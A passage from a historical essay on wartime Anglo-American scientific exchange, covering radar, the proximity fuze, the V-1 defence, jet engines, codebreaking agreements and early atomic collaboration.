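For the gun-laying project, Britain supplied the magnetron and much experience, but the main ideas were American. Canada's National Research Council worked on a parallel radar set along British lines. The Radiation Laboratory decided that its own radar should follow a target automatically, without operators turning handwheels.

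It did this by conical scanning, which Loomis had suggested. The beam points slightly to one side of the dish's axis and rotates around it many times a second. If the target is on the axis, the echo stays equally strong throughout the rotation, but if the target is above it, the echo strengthens each time the beam swings up and fades as it swings down. The radar works out the direction of the error from the moment when the echo is strongest, and motors turn the dish until the echo is steady again. In tests in February 1942, the experimental set located objects to within 0.06 degrees and 20 yards in range. At 10,000 yards, an error of 0.06 degrees is about 10 yards.

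General Electric and Westinghouse manufactured the set as the SCR-584. Baxter calls it the first Allied ground radar to surpass the German Würzburg, and it could also direct aircraft supporting an army. More than two years passed between the successful tests and its use in the defence of London, and by then the gunners had another American device to use with it.

### The proximity fuze

A shell with a time fuze bursts a set number of seconds after firing, so gunners must predict the target's distance as well as its direction. If the shell is travelling at 500 metres a second, a timing error of a tenth of a second moves the burst by 50 metres. A proximity fuze removes this error by setting off the shell when it detects the aircraft.

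The radio version of the fuze contains a tiny transmitter that uses the shell as its antenna. When the shell approaches an aircraft, the reflected wave returns at a slightly higher frequency than the transmitted one, and the two combine to produce a low-frequency beat. At a closing speed of 600 metres a second and a wavelength of 1.5 metres, there are 800 beats a second (2 × 600 ÷ 1.5). The beats get stronger as the gap closes, until they are strong enough to trigger the detonator. The fuze does not need a magnetron or measure the time an echo takes to return.

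Britain supplied reports on photoelectric, acoustic and radio fuzes in October 1940, along with the circuit for the radio type. The NDRC had already set up its own fuze group in August, called Section T, under the physicist Merle Tuve of the Carnegie Institution. The British had demonstrated that a fuze could sense an aircraft, but they had not made one that would survive being fired from a gun, with an acceleration about 15,000 times that of gravity. The radio fuze needed glass vacuum tubes, and at that acceleration a two-ounce component presses on its support with a force of nearly 1,900 pounds. According to Porter's account of the origins of the Johns Hopkins laboratory that grew out of Section T, most people thought that making millions of such fuzes was a pipe dream and wanted to concentrate on rockets and bombs, which accelerate more gently. Tuve and his colleague Richard Roberts tested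 that assumption.

The fuze shot down its first aircraft in January 1943, when the American cruiser *Helena* used it against a Japanese bomber. For nearly two years the Allies generally fired it only over the sea or their own territory, so that the Germans could not recover and copy an unexploded shell. They released it for use against troops in December 1944, during the Battle of the Bulge.

Churchill wrote after the war that Britain had developed the fuze and given it to the Americans to manufacture. Bush rejected this in his foreword, arguing that the British "wisely left the development of the electronic fuze to the Americans". Bush is closer to the truth on the difficult part, which was getting a circuit that worked on a bench to work in a shell. But he had directed the American programme, and he credits the British with an optical fuze without mentioning their radio designs. Britain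 contributed a starting point and evidence about which approaches had worked poorly, and the Americans developed the working weapon.

### The defence of London in 1944

On 13 June 1944 Germany began firing V-1 flying bombs, small pilotless jet aircraft with warheads of nearly a ton, at London. Air Marshal Sir Roderick Hill, who commanded the air defences, wrote in a despatch that The Gazette published in 1948 that the bombs came at 2,000 to 3,000 feet, the worst height for his gunners. They were too high for light guns and crossed the sky too fast for crews to aim heavy guns by hand. At a range of two kilometres, a bomb flying at 340 miles an hour can move through more than 4 degrees every second.

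In the first days of the main attack, about 100 bombs a day approached England. Fighters shot down some 30 per cent of them, guns and balloons together brought down 8 to 10 per cent, and more than half of those crossing the coast reached London. In February Roderick Hill and General Frederick Pile, who commanded the guns, had hoped for 128 American guns with the SCR-584 radar and electrical predictors, which calculated where to aim, but had not dared to rely on them because the equipment had yet to cross the Atlantic. It began to arrive in late June, and the crews then needed training.

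On 13 July Roderick Hill decided to move the whole belt of guns from the hills south of London to the coast. Ground echoes would interfere less with the radar there, most of the bombs would fall into the sea, and the gunners could fire proximity fuzes, which were too dangerous to use over inland towns and villages. He did not ask his superiors first, and the Air Ministry told him he would be personally responsible for the outcome. The move involved 23,000 men and women, and all the heavy guns were in action at the coast by dawn on 17 July.

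At first the results were poor. In the next six days 204 of 473 bombs reached London, because the gun belt now split the area in which the fighters worked. Then the guns improved quickly. *Flying Bomb Attacks* (1944), a New Zealand newspaper report, gives figures from Duncan Sandys, who chaired the committee on countermeasures. The guns destroyed 17 per cent of the bombs that entered their belt in the first week after the move and 74 per cent in the last. On 28 August, 97 bombs approached England. The defences brought down 90 (65 by guns, 23 by fighters and two by balloons), and only four reached London.

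It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from American equipment. The gunners had also gained a better position, more practice and freedom from the fear of hitting their own fighters, and Pile had replaced many mobile guns with static ones turned by electric power. But Roderick Hill wrote that the SCR-584 and the new predictors were "destined to contribute very largely to the ultimate success of the guns". His account of the earlier failures supports his view, because the gunners' main problem had been following the target quickly enough, and the SCR-584 did this automatically. The proximity fuze compensated for errors in range. British and American guns both used this equipment, and American crews manned about one-eighth of the heavy guns on the south coast.

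Bush overstated the fuze's role when he wrote that it "ended the V-1 attack on London". The main attack ended because Allied armies captured the launching sites at the beginning of September. Fighters also destroyed more bombs than the guns did over the whole campaign, about 1,900 against 1,300 by Sandys's count. Some of the fighter pilots' success came from a simple rangefinder that Sir Thomas Merton produced after more elaborate radio devices had failed. It cost little more than a shilling.

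The same combination later defended the port of Antwerp, which the Allied armies depended on for supplies. The defences destroyed over 70 per cent of the more than 2,500 V-1s heading for the vital area around the docks, and only 211 landed there.

### The jet engine

The jet engine owed much less to Tizard's visit. His party handed over reports on jet propulsion, but they lacked the detail needed to build an engine. At the 2015 anniversary, MIT News reported, President Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, credited the magnetron's disclosure, or perhaps the mission as a whole, with leading to "the design of Whittle's jet engine". But Frank Whittle, an RAF officer, had run his first engine in 1937, three years before the mission.

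The real transfer came in 1941, after General Henry Arnold, the head of the Army Air Corps, saw Whittle's work on a visit to England that spring and the British agreed to share it. An engine, drawings of a more advanced one and a small team from Whittle's company, Power Jets, flew to the United States at the beginning of October. The Army gave the job of building an American version to General Electric, which had long experience with turbosuperchargers, pumps driven by hot exhaust gas that force more air into a piston engine. Like Whittle's engine, a turbosupercharger has a compressor and a hot turbine on one shaft. General Electric had a version running in April 1942, and two of these engines powered the first American jet aircraft, the Bell XP-59A, a year after Whittle's engine arrived.

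The Bell aircraft was no faster than good piston-engined fighters, and the Air Forces used it mainly for training. General Electric then designed a much larger engine, of about 4,000 pounds' thrust, for the Lockheed P-80. A few P-80s reached Italy before the war ended but did not fight. Britain's own jet fighter, the Gloster Meteor, was in action against flying bombs by August 1944. During the war Britain got very little back for the engine beyond a Bell jet to test, which it received in exchange for a Meteor. Of the three technologies, the jet engine brought Britain the least in return, and American production of it contributed least to victory.

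### How much time the mission saved

By 1940 inventors in several countries had thought of the cavity magnetron. Blanchard and colleagues show that, besides the American, Soviet and Japanese tubes, there were German patents from 1935 and 1938 with cavities in the anode, the positive electrode. A German engineer reported in May 1943 that the firm Telefunken already knew the principle from Soviet work of 1936. Bernard Lovell, who had worked on British centimetric radar, read the report in 2001 and asked whether the secrecy had been necessary. Shigeru Nakajima, whose Japanese tube had produced 500 watts in April 1939, saw the Birmingham magnetron in a London museum in 1953 and was astonished that he could not at first tell it from his own.

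None of these tubes had led to a useful radar. The Soviet one could not exceed 300 watts without burning out its cathode, a problem Megaw had solved with the French coated cathode. Britain had both that cathode and the cavities, and its air war made the need for the device obvious.

As early as 1934, the Army's Signal Corps and the radio company RCA used a 9-centimetre magnetron of about 2.5 watts to detect a ship half a mile off. By 1936, as Brittain describes, the Signal Corps had concluded that magnetrons were too weak to find aircraft and had turned to longer waves. Low power severely limited range, which grows with the fourth root of power. A transmitter giving 40 watts, roughly the output of Oliphant's klystrons, would reach only a quarter as far as one giving 10 kilowatts. At 40 watts, the Radiation Laboratory's first airborne set would have found an aircraft at a little over one mile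 instead of five, too short a range to be much use in searching for a bomber at night.

The two-year figure in Stimson's diary came from Loomis, a few days after he had seen the drawings. Blanchard and colleagues give the Allies a lead of two or three years over German radar, but that lead also reflects everything the Allies did with the magnetron afterwards. Neither figure measures what would have happened without the mission.

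The delay would probably have been shorter because Bell already employed Samuel, who had patented a cavity magnetron, and the NDRC now had money and a committee looking for this kind of transmitter. Randall, Boot and Megaw had gone from a rough design to 10 kilowatts in about eight months, with help from the French cathode. An American group might have done the same in a year or so, although many laboratories had tried and failed.

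Britain would also have shared the magnetron eventually without the mission. It dropped nearly all restrictions on information when Roosevelt proposed Lend-Lease in January 1941, and it could hardly have kept centimetric radar from the United States once the two countries were fighting together after December 1941. The Americans would therefore have started at most about fifteen months later, and perhaps only four or five. About a year is a generous estimate of the time the mission saved, and two years looks too high.

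A year's delay would still have mattered a great deal. The Radiation Laboratory began work on the gun-laying radar in October 1940, and the SCR-584 reached London's defences in June 1944. If work had started fifteen months later and gone at the same pace, the radar would have arrived in September 1945. Even if wartime urgency had recovered half of the lost time, it would have arrived in early 1945, months after the main V-1 attack. The delay would have affected the U-boat war less, because Britain was making its own centimetric sets and the Americans contributed few of those in use before the spring of 1943.

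The Americans received the magnetron together with Edward Bowen's specification and the advice to build one large civilian laboratory, and British improvements followed. In September 1941 John Sayers at Birmingham wired alternate segments of the magnetron's copper block together, which kept the cavities oscillating in the right pattern and stopped the tube from jumping to a neighbouring frequency. Redhead gives an efficiency of 12 per cent for an ordinary tube and 55 per cent for a "strapped" one in the same magnetic field. Oliphant was in the United States at the time and told the Americans and Canadians, who immediately applied the change to every magnetron they were making.

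### Patents and the post-war market

The sceptics warned in 1940 that Britain would give its competitors a commercial advantage. How much Britain lost depends partly on what it could otherwise have sold. Britain had a technical lead, but its legal claim to the magnetron was weaker. Companies around the world filed about 2,000 magnetron patents between 1920 and 1945, according to Blanchard and colleagues, and Bell, one of the firms that would have been paying Britain, held a 1934 patent for a tube with four cavities. British lawyers could have claimed Megaw's and Randall and Boot's particular improvements, but would have struggled to claim the cavity magnetron itself.

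Even a generous royalty would not have changed Britain's finances. A 5 per cent royalty on all $1.5 billion worth of radar in which the NDRC had a part would have brought Britain $75 million over five years, and the magnetron was only one component of each set. At the end of 1940 Britain's commitments in the United States were already nearly $10 billion, more than a hundred times as much. Bargaining for royalties in the autumn of 1940 would also have delayed the laboratory, as patent questions were then delaying the drawings of a gun turret.

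The patent agreement of August 1942 let each government use the other's inventions for war production and left each to compensate its own inventors. Britain did so through a Royal Commission after the war. Randall, Boot and Sayers received £36,000 between them for the magnetron in 1949, and Whittle had received £100,000 for the jet engine in 1948. These were large sums for individuals but tiny compared with the value of the industries based on their inventions.

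Britain's larger loss was in manufacturing experience. The two British firms had made about 2,000 magnetrons by the end of 1941. According to histories of Raytheon, that company alone was making about 2,600 a day by the end of the war. American firms had learned to make centimetric equipment cheaply and in bulk, and they now had trained engineers, test instruments and production lines that Britain would not have gained through royalties. Baxter calls the result a billion-dollar industry.

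But disclosure was only one cause of the American advantage. Most of it came from $3 billion of American orders, which Britain could not have matched even if it had kept the magnetron secret. British companies also had access to much of what the Americans had learned, because the Radiation Laboratory wrote up its $141 million research programme in 28 volumes, which a New York publisher began selling in 1947.

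The history of the jet engine supports the same conclusion. Britain gave the United States its design in 1941, yet in the late 1940s the American firm Pratt & Whitney took a licence to build a Rolls-Royce engine, the Nene, for US Navy fighters. British engineers had kept improving their engines after sharing the first one, so they still had a design worth buying. Britain fell behind in radar mainly because it lacked the money and factories to exploit its lead, which was why Tizard had gone to America.

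## How one visit became a permanent exchange, 1941 to 1946

Much of what made the magnetron useful crossed the Atlantic after Tizard had gone home, including Sayers's strapping, the British receivers and the reports from night-fighter crews. Continuing the exchange required offices and staff. The two countries had set up such an arrangement once before, in 1918, when the American National Research Council posted scientists to London, Paris and Rome. Lisle's *The Origins, Work, and Legacy of the World War I Science Attachés* quotes the London attaché, the physicist Henry Bumstead, who found that as many as six American investigators had asked the British the same questions within two or three months, each unaware of the others. The attachés sent home 1,650 reports, and Bumstead saw no sign that the British were keeping any technical secret from him. But the money came from a presidential emergency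 fund, the State Department would not recognise the posts unless Congress acted, and the programme ended in 1919.

### Two offices

Under the first plan, which Tizard and three colleagues agreed with the NDRC on 27 September 1940, Britain, Canada and the United States would exchange scientific information through Ottawa, where Fowler was already stationed. Cockcroft, Fowler and the NDRC's Carroll Wilson wrote the details, and the American service secretaries approved them on 25 October. Baxter says the Ottawa route proved inadequate through no fault of Fowler's, but does not say why. One likely reason is that every question between Washington and London had to pass through a third capital.

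On 25 November Cockcroft proposed a British scientific office in Washington. The Americans agreed, and also wanted an office of their own in London. Bush wrote to Tizard on 13 December hoping for an invitation, but London did not send one until 20 January 1941, ten days after the Lend-Lease Bill went to Congress. During the delay, British supply ministers were trying to make disclosure depend on American behaviour over supplies.

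James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, asked Bush to let him open the London office. He testified for the Lend-Lease Bill shortly before he sailed, and the White House used his departure to tell the public for the first time that the two countries were exchanging scientific information. German propaganda claimed that he was going to help the British start gas warfare. He landed on 1 March, and Roosevelt signed the Lend-Lease Act ten days later. Baxter writes that all hesitation then vanished and that Conant's party found laboratories and ministries open to them. Frederick Hovde, a university administrator, stayed to run the office, and 26 American scientists visited Britain in its first nine months.

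Conant and his hosts discussed a division of work in which the British, with the front close by, would make most of the quick improvements, while the Americans would do more of the long research, as insurance against a war of four years or more. Conant also proposed sending Americans to learn how to run a radar warning system under attack. Roosevelt approved, and the US Army sent 350 men to England between August and November 1941, while the United States was still neutral. In August the Foreign Office also asked its ambassador in Washington to find out whether Britain could recruit a limited number of young American scientists for its own research establishments (Foreign Office, 1941).

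The British Central Scientific Office in Washington was the counterpart to Hovde's. Its director was Charles Darwin, a physicist who headed the National Physical Laboratory and a grandson of the naturalist. According to *Studies of Overseas Supply* (Hall and Wrigley, 1956), a British official history, the office carried the main burden of liaison from January 1941, but Baxter dates its opening to April. The dates probably differ because Fowler had already set up a small office in Washington, which Darwin took over. The government told Parliament on 30 April that the scheme was in operation (Hansard, 1941). The office was to make sure that Canada received whatever Britain gave the United States, and to leave professional military matters to the service attachés.

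The two offices soon came to an arrangement in which Hovde's collected British information for Americans and Darwin's collected American information for the British. Each also got into the habit of handing out some of its own country's information as "a sort of bait", a mild return to barter even though the official policy by then was general interchange.

Darwin could not master every subject, so he chose breadth. His reports mixed exact detail, vague descriptions of things he had seen, and hearsay. Hall and Wrigley seem faintly amused by them, a judgement that MacLeod (1994), in *All for Each and Each for All*, calls one-sided. There was a good case for Darwin's method, because in 1940 the British departments could name little they wanted from America except the Norden bombsight. A British laboratory that heard even a rumour of an American project at least knew there was something to ask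 about. Darwin's secretary, W. L. Webster, also noticed when American departments were duplicating one another's work, and he fairly often brought the US Army, the US Navy and the NDRC together early in a project.

Baxter mentions another benefit, which nobody seems to have planned. An NDRC scientist whose idea the US Navy had turned down could already take it to the US Army, and now he could also take it to the British. A remark from London that the Germans were working on something similar might help a project more than a pile of memoranda.

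Companies exchanged commercial information directly. The British government had much stronger wartime powers over its companies than the American government had over its own, and neither scientific office could order a manufacturer to share information. The offices therefore let companies with transatlantic affiliates pass on valuable knowledge through their usual business links. Most American firms were more forthcoming than the British had expected. The exception was heavy chemicals, where the Central Scientific Office tried for a long time to learn about American manufacturing processes and failed completely.

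The British office nearly withered. Scientists at home were overworked and being bombed, and many did not realise how much American laboratories could do for them. The Ministry of Supply, which funded the office, tended to see it as a technical post office. After Darwin's appointment ended, Webster and a chemist ran it with little support through the first half of 1942, just as American research was gathering pace. An inquiry that summer by A. C. Egerton of the Royal Society found the office very useful but badly understaffed. Webster had resigned by the time London accepted the findings. In September the office, which never had more than eleven staff, moved to the Ministry of Production, backed by a committee of senior scientists in London. By then the British service missions in Washington had their own radar experts, so the office turned to materials, drugs, industrial processes and longer-term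 research.

### Working in the same laboratory

Edward Bowen's post at the Radiation Laboratory was the first of many such exchanges. The Americans later opened a branch of the laboratory on the grounds of the Telecommunications Research Establishment (TRE), the main British radar laboratory. By the autumn of 1943 another American group was working there on jamming German radar, and the RAF used its designs in 1944. The group's parent laboratory at Harvard had agreed to concentrate on longer-term problems, much as Conant had suggested.

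Through these contacts, Britain and the United States slowly agreed on a common system for the sets with which friendly aircraft answered a radar signal. Without one, an American ship could mistake a British aircraft for an enemy. In September 1940 the Air Ministry decided to develop a new design, the Mark 3, partly because the United States might enter the war. The Americans had their own system, which the British disliked. In the autumn of 1941 the British explained the Mark 3 to American officers, flew a model to the United States and ran elaborate tests of it in Wales. In July 1942 an American committee recommended it as the standard for both countries.

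The Mark 3 worked badly when the sky was crowded, and the Germans could trigger its replies to get warning of a raid. The Americans had begun work on a successor by June 1942 and suggested that an international group develop it. British scientists joined them at the Naval Research Laboratory later that year, in what Hall and Wrigley call the first combined British and American research effort in radio. In the spring of 1943 the TRE team working on a related British project also moved to Washington, partly because British radio factories were too busy to make the equipment. Companies had production contracts by the end of the war, but the group broke up in October 1945 before the new system could replace the Mark 3.

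### Codebreaking

The exchange of codebreaking secrets began separately and moved more slowly. After the US Navy rejected the British approach of June 1940, the US Army took it up. On 1 September Colonel Spencer Akin, who ran the Army's codebreaking service, and William Friedman, his principal assistant, proposed a full exchange with the British. The Army could not intercept German or Italian military messages, so it had an obvious reason to want the exchange. Four days later General Strong, who was in London with Roosevelt's mission, cabled to ask whether Washington would trade information on German, Italian and Japanese codes. The American naval attaché said Strong had already made the offer to a room of astonished British officers.

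Benson quotes officers in Washington who disagreed about what to exchange. Commander Laurance Safford, the head of Navy codebreaking, would exchange intercepted messages but not the methods for reading them. General Mauborgne, the Army's Chief Signal Officer, would exchange the methods but thought a constant exchange of intercepts unnecessary. Marshall, Stimson and eventually Roosevelt approved the Army's plan. By the time the plan reached Stimson in early October, the Army could offer its work on Purple, the machine cipher Japan used for diplomatic messages. Its codebreakers had built a copy of the machine without ever seeing the original, and on 27 September they produced their first solution of Purple messages.

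The Navy, still reluctant, built the extra Purple machines for the British. Two Army and two Navy officers under Captain Abraham Sinkov took two of them to Bletchley Park early in 1941. Benson says they left on 17 January on the battleship that had just brought a British staff delegation to America, but this is probably about a week too early, because the delegation was still preparing to leave London on the 13th.

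Sinkov's party stayed for about two months. The British described their work on German, Italian, Japanese, Russian and Latin American ciphers, and gave the naval officers direction-finding equipment to take home. Then, with Churchill's approval, they disclosed that they were reading Enigma, which Tizard had not been allowed to share. The Americans could take no notes and received no documents on the solution, and Sinkov promised to tell only three men: Mauborgne, Friedman and General Miles of Army intelligence. Benson judges that the briefing was not enough for the Americans to repeat the British success.

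This reversed the magnetron exchange of 1940, when Britain had supplied a working device and its drawings and the Americans had mostly talked. The Americans now handed over working machines, while Britain only discussed its most important secret. The British still had good reason for caution, but the Americans received much less than they gave.

The two sides expanded the arrangement gradually. In February 1941 the Admiralty authorised its officers in the Far East to exchange material with the US Navy in the Philippines, and a Purple machine went to Singapore soon afterwards. In June Bletchley and the US Navy's codebreakers in Washington began a regular exchange, mostly by air pouch. In August Alastair Denniston, the head of Bletchley Park, visited Washington, and a British officer then joined the US Army's codebreakers as permanent liaison. Denniston was disturbed to find the US Navy attacking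 the German naval Enigma by itself. He had hoped the Americans would concentrate on Japan, for security and to avoid wasted effort. Allies are likely to go looking for a secret they know exists but do not have, and the limited briefing at Bletchley had left the US Navy in roughly that position.

Britain eventually gave way, and by the summer of 1942, according to Burke (2001), it was supplying the US Navy with details of the Bombe, the machine that searched for the daily Enigma settings. That autumn the two navies made the Holden Agreement. The U.S. Navy Department's *U. S. Navy Department Agreement with the Admiralty* (1942) is dated 1 October, while the National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in Cryptologic History" Calendar* (2023) gives the 2nd for the signing. The agreement's opening terms came from Commander Edward Travis, who had taken over from Denniston. Britain would stop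 trying to break Japanese naval codes at Kilindini in Kenya, keeping only a unit there to read messages with solutions supplied by others. The US Navy took overall responsibility for Japanese naval codes, with the British still taking part. Britain was now doing much more than sharing secrets, because it was giving up some of its own capacity and relying on an ally to replace it.

The US Army had proposed an exchange first, but it took longer to reach a comparable agreement, and relations were tense at the end of 1942. *British-U.S. Navy COMINT Agreements of 1943–44*, a chapter in a history of American wartime codebreaking, attributes the Navy's easier relations partly to its organisation, which let its codebreakers settle policy themselves, and partly to contacts made before Pearl Harbor. In April 1943 Friedman and two Army colleagues visited Bletchley, and on 17 May the Army and the British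 signed the BRUSA Agreement. It provided for exchanging staff and for joint rules on who could see decoded messages and how they should be handled. The rules mattered because carelessness by either country could now ruin the other's best source.

On 5 March 1946 British and American officers signed a peacetime intelligence agreement, later known as the UKUSA Agreement, to succeed their wartime one. Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined later, and it is still the basis for intelligence sharing among the five countries. Scientific liaison also continued after the war. The British office in Washington, by then shared with other Commonwealth countries, stayed open. In late 1947 the State Department sent a biochemist to its own science office in London, the first American science attaché since the posts of 1918 lapsed.

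### Did the mission change the alliance?

David Zimmerman argues that the habits of trust formed during Tizard's visit mattered even more than the devices. Oliver quotes his claim of a "profound psychological impact", which Zimmerman thinks overcame the petty national worries about security that would otherwise have hindered an open exchange. Oliver calls the book important but says that this passage "will not bear close scrutiny". Another, warmer review says that the mission "altered irrevocably" the customs of allied collaboration in defence science, and credits Zimmerman's detail with showing that some of the myths about it were exaggerated.

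Security concerns plainly survived, contrary to the second half of Zimmerman's claim, and in codebreaking they were hardly petty. Britain kept Enigma from Tizard's hosts, tried to restore bargaining in December 1940 and then swore Sinkov to secrecy. Two years after the mission, the American military cut Britain off from atomic information.

The case for a psychological effect is stronger. Admiral Bowen went from disbelieving in British radar to citing it in support of his own plans, and Stimson was delighted, but the Signal Corps felt that the British had made its work look worse than it was. But these are the reactions of a few officials, and nobody measured opinion before and after. The mission was also not the first contact. MacLeod notes that Zimmerman himself traces this phase of technical co-operation to January 1938 or earlier, and suggests calling Tizard's visit "the end of the beginning".

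There is a strong case that Lend-Lease did more than the mission to make the exchange permanent. After the mission, the British government hesitated over the scientific offices until Roosevelt committed himself to supplying Britain. By Hall and Wrigley's figures, Lend-Lease eventually provided about 17 per cent of all the munitions available to the Commonwealth during the war. A government receiving help on that scale had little to gain by bargaining over individual devices such as a gun turret. But Lend-Lease does not explain where the offices came from, because Cockcroft had drafted the plan for the Washington office, and Bush was asking for one in London, before there was a Lend-Lease bill. Without the mission, the British would probably have agreed to share information in early 1941 but would still have had to work out how.

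Meanwhile, the military staffs were building their own connections. The Chiefs of Staff Committee's *British United States Technical Conversations* (1941), a note dated 13 January, records that Raymond Lee, the American military attaché in London, wanted the two countries to define their channels for exchanging information and agree how to put them on a war footing. He advised against the word "mission", which Americans took to mean a group coming to receive instruction. The secret staff talks that followed in Washington settled a common strategy in case the United States entered the war, and the British delegation became the core of a permanent staff there. Tizard's party had no part in strategy, and its success can hardly explain talks that both governments needed anyway.

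American entry into the war made less difference to scientific cooperation than one might expect. Hall and Wrigley write that for at least a year before Pearl Harbor, scientists in the two countries had treated each other much as they treated colleagues in their own government's laboratories. This overstates how close they were, since Hall and Wrigley also describe in the same chapter how slowly ordinary British researchers took an interest in American work. Still, the offices, the visits and Bowen's post were all in place before December 1941, so the scientists did not have to set them up in a hurry.

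The codebreaking partnership grew mainly out of the war and had little to do with the mission. Benson describes the two countries as limited partners at the time of Pearl Harbor and says that full partnership did not follow automatically. The Navy reached an agreement with the British ten months after Pearl Harbor and the Army after seventeen, once both countries were fighting the U-boats and needed each other's results every day. Akin and Friedman wrote their proposal on 1 September 1940, the day before the Army first met Tizard, so he cannot have prompted it. Mauborgne had just met Tizard in his office when he backed Strong's offer on 7 September, and the meeting may have encouraged him. But Roosevelt's decision in July to let his services talk to the British led to the exchanges on both codes and radar, and the codebreakers then needed more than two years to become as open as the radar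 scientists had become in weeks.

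## The atomic bomb and the limits of reciprocity, 1940 to 1958

The exchanges on radar and codes support Hill's belief that an ally who receives secrets will eventually return them, but atomic research is a harder test. The British and American governments at first shared atomic research as openly as they had radar, but they had stopped by early 1943, and in 1946 an American law barred sharing it with any foreign country, including Britain. Full exchange resumed only in 1958.

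### An idea without a device

Oliphant's department at Birmingham produced the first cavity magnetron and, within weeks, the first sound argument for an atomic bomb. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees from Austria and Germany, could not join the radar work because they counted as enemy aliens, so they worked on uranium. They set out the argument in a six-page memorandum in March 1940.

A neutron that strikes a uranium nucleus can split it, releasing energy and two or three new neutrons. Those can split more nuclei, but in a small lump most of them escape through the surface first. A larger lump loses a smaller share of its neutrons, because the number of nuclei grows with the cube of the radius and the surface area only with the square. Above a certain mass, called the critical mass, enough neutrons split nuclei for the reaction to grow by itself.

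Physicists had supposed that an atomic bomb would take tons of uranium. Frisch and Peierls instead considered pure uranium-235, the form that splits most easily, which makes up about one atom in 140 of the natural metal. Lee's *Crucial?* (2022), a history of Britain's part in the bomb, gives their result as a sphere about 4 centimetres across, weighing roughly a kilogram. Their estimate was too low. By the end of 1942 American officials expected to need about 15 kilograms, or 25 for an efficient bomb, but either amount was light enough for an aircraft to carry.

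Tizard put the odds against an atomic weapon at 100,000 to one, but his mission told the Americans about the idea anyway. Brown records in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that Cockcroft described the memorandum to several university groups that autumn. Members of the mission also visited Enrico Fermi, the Italian physicist working on uranium at Columbia University in New York. Fermi was very sceptical. He was trying to start a slow, steady chain reaction in ordinary uranium as a source of heat and was not looking for a bomb.

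The British found the American work smaller and less advanced than their own. Fermi, a French group in Cambridge and George Laurence in Ottawa were all studying slow reactions, but the British reported after returning home that these probably had no bearing on the war. They were wrong, because a reactor that uses slow reactions also makes plutonium, which turned out to be a second bomb material.

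Tizard's party cannot have carried the Maud Report, the British study of whether a bomb was possible, though popular lists of what was in the box often include it. The committee responsible did not finish the report until July 1941. The memorandum was probably not in the box either, since Brown says nobody made a copy. The mission's own account of 28 October has no heading for uranium.

The atomic talks had little effect, mainly because the mission had nothing to demonstrate. Cockcroft could switch on a magnetron at Bell, but all he had for the bomb was a calculation that Tizard doubted and Fermi could not easily check.

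### The Maud Report and Roosevelt's offer

In 1940 the British government set up the Maud Committee, a small group of senior scientists, to look into the memorandum's claims. After a year of research at several universities, James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, drafted the committee's report. It concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible and could be ready by the end of 1943. It recommended that Britain pursue the bomb with the highest priority and continue collaborating with the United States. By September 1941 Churchill and the chiefs of staff had agreed to go ahead with the bomb. The project, called Tube Alloys, came under Sir John Anderson, a senior minister, with Wallace Akers of Imperial Chemical Industries as its director.

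Washington was slow to react. On 2 August Darwin, who was running the British scientific office there, wrote that Bush and Conant thought it time to examine "whether the whole business should be continued at all". Oliphant arrived later that month, on the visit when he also told the Americans about strapping the magnetron, and learned that the committee's findings had not reached the key physicists. He persuaded Ernest Lawrence, who had recruited for the Radiation Laboratory, and Lawrence spoke to Conant. On 9 October Bush and Vice President Henry Wallace briefed Roosevelt on the American and British research. Bush (1942) reminded the President of this briefing in a letter the following March.

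Roosevelt wrote to Churchill within days to propose a joint project. Villa compared the American, British and Canadian archives in *Alliance Politics and Atomic Collaboration, 1941-1943* and found the offer more generous than earlier historians had supposed. The envoy who delivered the letter said that the American government would pay for research and development. Because the United States was still neutral, Roosevelt and Bush thought the two countries should do the work together in Canada.

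Until then, atomic research had followed the pattern of radar. Britain had disclosed its results without a guarantee of anything in return, and about three months after the Maud Report the Americans responded with an offer worth far more than anything they had given Tizard. But this time the British government did not take it up. Hovde, who ran the American office in London, raised the subject with Anderson and Lord Cherwell in November, and they held back, citing doubts about American security. Margaret Gowing, the official British historian of the project, believed that Churchill had answered Roosevelt's letter, but Villa found no direct reply in either leader's files.

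Cherwell was the new title of Frederick Lindemann, Churchill's closest scientific adviser. Shortly before the Maud Report appeared, he had warned Churchill that whoever owned a plant for separating uranium could "dictate terms to the rest of the world". However much he trusted his neighbour, he said, he did not want to put himself "completely at his mercy", so he advised against pressing the Americans to do the work.

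Cherwell had a reasonable point, because a bomb that only one ally possessed would give that ally power over the other. An extra radar set in American hands did Britain no harm, and after 1941 it usually helped. British officials who had shared radar freely were therefore more reluctant to share work on the bomb. But Cherwell's advice made sense only if Britain could build the plant itself. The security objection was weaker, because Soviet agents had already penetrated the British project.

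The Americans also knew why the British were aloof, because they had received a draft of the Maud Report explaining that Britain might keep control of the weapon if the Americans stayed out of its development. Villa finds that by April 1942 the Americans had concluded that Britain had rejected their offer, and that they were ready to go on alone.

### The American project overtakes Tube Alloys

Britain could not build the plant because of the difficulty of separating uranium. Uranium-235 and the much commoner uranium-238 are chemically identical, so no ordinary chemical process will pull them apart. The favoured British method, gaseous diffusion, pumped a gas called uranium hexafluoride through porous barriers. Its molecules have a mass of 349 units if they contain uranium-235 and 352 if they contain uranium-238, and the lighter ones get through slightly faster, in the ratio

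√(352 ÷ 349) ≈ 1.0043

Each barrier therefore enriches the gas by at most 0.43 per cent. Raising the share of uranium-235 from 0.7 to 90 per cent would take about 1,700 barriers in a row even if each worked perfectly. The Americans planned a plant with 4,600.

Nobody could build an atomic bomb in a workshop, as Randall and Boot had built the cavity magnetron with a drill and a copper block. In 1942 Britain was spending about £430,000 a year on atomic research, while the American project was spending £8.75 million and had awarded construction contracts worth £100 million. A British study of an independent programme concluded that it would need 20,000 workers and half a million tons of steel, and would probably take too long to affect the war in Europe.

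Roosevelt had told Bush in March 1942 that he wanted work on the bomb pushed "with due regard to time" (*Roosevelt's Memo to Bush*, 1942). On 30 July Anderson warned Churchill that Britain's pioneering research was "a dwindling asset" and that Britain would soon have little to bring to a merger. A week later he proposed co-operation to Bush. Villa, comparing this proposal with Anderson's advice to Churchill, thinks it sounded to the Americans like an admission that the British effort was collapsing, combined with a demand for a full partner's share of control. Bush avoided most of the proposal, saying only that he would welcome a joint British and Canadian research group in Canada.

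Churchill and Roosevelt agreed on unrestricted sharing when they met in June 1942. Churchill took this as a promise, but nobody wrote it down. According to the International Churchill Society (2013), this let the Americans in charge of the project be ignorant of the policy, or pretend to be. In September General Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, took over what became known as the Manhattan Project. He distrusted the British and insisted on strict secrecy.

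### The restriction of exchange

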